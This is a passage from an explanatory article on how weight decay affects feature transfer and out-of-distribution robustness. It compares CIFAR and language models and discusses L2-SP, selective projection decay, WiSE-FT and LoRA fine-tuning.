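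This can't be the full explanation, because Han and colleagues also tested frozen features. They trained linear classifiers on the models' features to recognize the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Accuracy generally rose with λ in all five groups of models and at every layer. Decay made information easier to read out of these models but harder to read out of the CIFAR networks.

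A more likely reason is the breadth of the training task. A CIFAR-10 network only has to sort images into ten classes, and after 200 passes it can discard nearly all other information without raising its training loss. Images from the same class may end up with almost the same features, which would leave only about ten distinct points, too few to tell a hundred classes apart. A language model has to predict tens of thousands of tokens and is trained on its text only once. Sentiment and topic help it predict the next word, so decay should be less likely to remove them.

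Work on self-supervised training with images supports this reading. According to Han and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that weight decay made image features more transferable in this setting. The difference is therefore not simply between images and language. The smaller loss when moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 also fits this reading.

The comparison has several confounds. The CIFAR networks used SGD and repeated data, while the language models used AdamW and a single pass, so decay also affected the size of the training steps differently. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same images with coarse labels, fine labels or no labels, vary λ in each case, and measure transfer with both frozen features and full fine-tuning. If breadth is the reason, the harm from decay should shrink as the labels become finer.

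### Which features does decay remove?

Weight decay weakens the features that reduce the training loss least for the weight they require, regardless of how useful they will be on future data. It helps on shifted data if those features would have misled the model, and hurts if they would have been useful.

| | Feature adds little in training | Feature helps a lot in training |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading on new data | Decay can remove it and help | Decay tends to keep it |
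| Needed on new data | Decay can remove it and do harm | Decay tends to keep it |

The difference between two thermometers that nearly always agree belongs in the top left. So do the features that had no effect on the labels in an artificial test by Wen and colleagues, who trained a model on three environments and tested it on a fourth. Without a penalty, the model used these features to fit noise. An L2 penalty cut the squared error from 63.9 to 13.6 in the new environment and from 29.3 to 3.6 on ID data.

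In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label so well that stronger weight decay in ordinary training made the network rely on it even more. Reweighting the groups makes the background a poor predictor on the weighted data, so decay can then help.

The details that CIFAR-100 needs but CIFAR-10 doesn't are in the bottom left, and rare tokens may be too. The features behind sentiment and topic in language models are probably in the bottom right. Unseen combinations fit the same scheme, because a rule that explains many training examples offsets its weight penalty more easily than a separate entry for each combination does.

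The position of a feature in this table is usually inferred from accuracy. Few of these experiments directly measured which features disappeared as λ rose, and stronger decay also changes the step size and the fit to the training data, which can affect accuracy too. A direct test would measure the misleading feature and the useful one separately at each λ. For Waterbirds, this would mean training two linear classifiers on the outputs of the same frozen network, one to recognize the background and one to recognize the bird.

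### Decay towards pretrained weights

When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, shrinking the weights towards zero can erase knowledge that the new data don't cover. An alternative is to pull them towards their pretrained values instead. This method, called L2-SP, adds the penalty

(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ stands for the pretrained weights. With w₀ = 0, it is the ordinary L2 penalty.

In a linear model, the learned weight in a direction with variance s becomes

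w = (s·w* + λw₀)/(s + λ)

where w* is the weight that best fits the new data. With λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 moves 91% of the way to the new value. A direction with variance 0.01 moves only 9% of the way and otherwise keeps its pretrained weight. Ordinary decay would leave 9% of w* there and nothing of w₀. So where the new data contain little information, L2-SP falls back on what the model already knew. This should help on OOD data if the pretrained model was good there.

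Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, found that weight decay's pull often does too little. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on clip art from the DomainNet data set. They then tested it on clip art (in-distribution) and on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings (out-of-distribution).

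Their own method, selective projection decay, pulls a layer back towards its pretrained weights only at certain steps. It compares the layer's total movement since the start of fine-tuning with the direction in which the current gradient would move it. If the two broadly agree, the layer moves freely. If the gradient would move the layer back towards the pretrained weights, the method applies the pull, by an amount that depends on how much the latest step increased the layer's distance from them. The λ values of the two methods are on different scales.

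| Method | Distance from pretrained weights | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| Selective, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |
| Selective, λ = 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 45.7% |

L2-SP kept the weights closer to their pretrained values without improving out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and a strong penalty prevented the model from learning the new task. Two models at the same distance of 0.34 from the pretrained weights differed by 4 points in OOD accuracy. Distance alone therefore can't explain the success of Tian and colleagues' method, which they attribute to staying close to the pretrained weights, and which layers move and when must also matter.

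L2-SP did much better on another task, labeling each pixel of a photograph. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a model for this task and tested it on images with added fog, blur, noise or changes in brightness. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 44.0 without a pull to 56.7 with L2-SP and 60.1 with the selective method. ID scores also rose, from 66.0 to 73.5 and 74.3. Plain fine-tuning had apparently overfitted, so even a uniform pull could help. But on ImageNet, L2-SP lowered average OOD accuracy from 47.0% to 46.1%, while the selective method raised it to 50.1%.

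On ImageNet, an even simpler method, WiSE-FT, did better on OOD data. It fine-tunes the model and then averages its weights with the pretrained ones. It reached 55.6% on the OOD sets, but its ID accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.2% for the selective method. The benefit of pulling weights toward their pretrained values depends on how well the pretrained model already handles shifted data. Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored 48.6% on these OOD sets, higher than after plain fine-tuning.

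Many developers already pull a model towards its pretrained weights by using ordinary weight decay with LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning large models with fewer resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that it adds to them, so shrinking the correction towards zero moves the model back towards its pretrained state. Weight decay can therefore protect old knowledge in LoRA, whereas in full fine-tuning it shrinks the pretrained weights themselves and can erase that knowledge.
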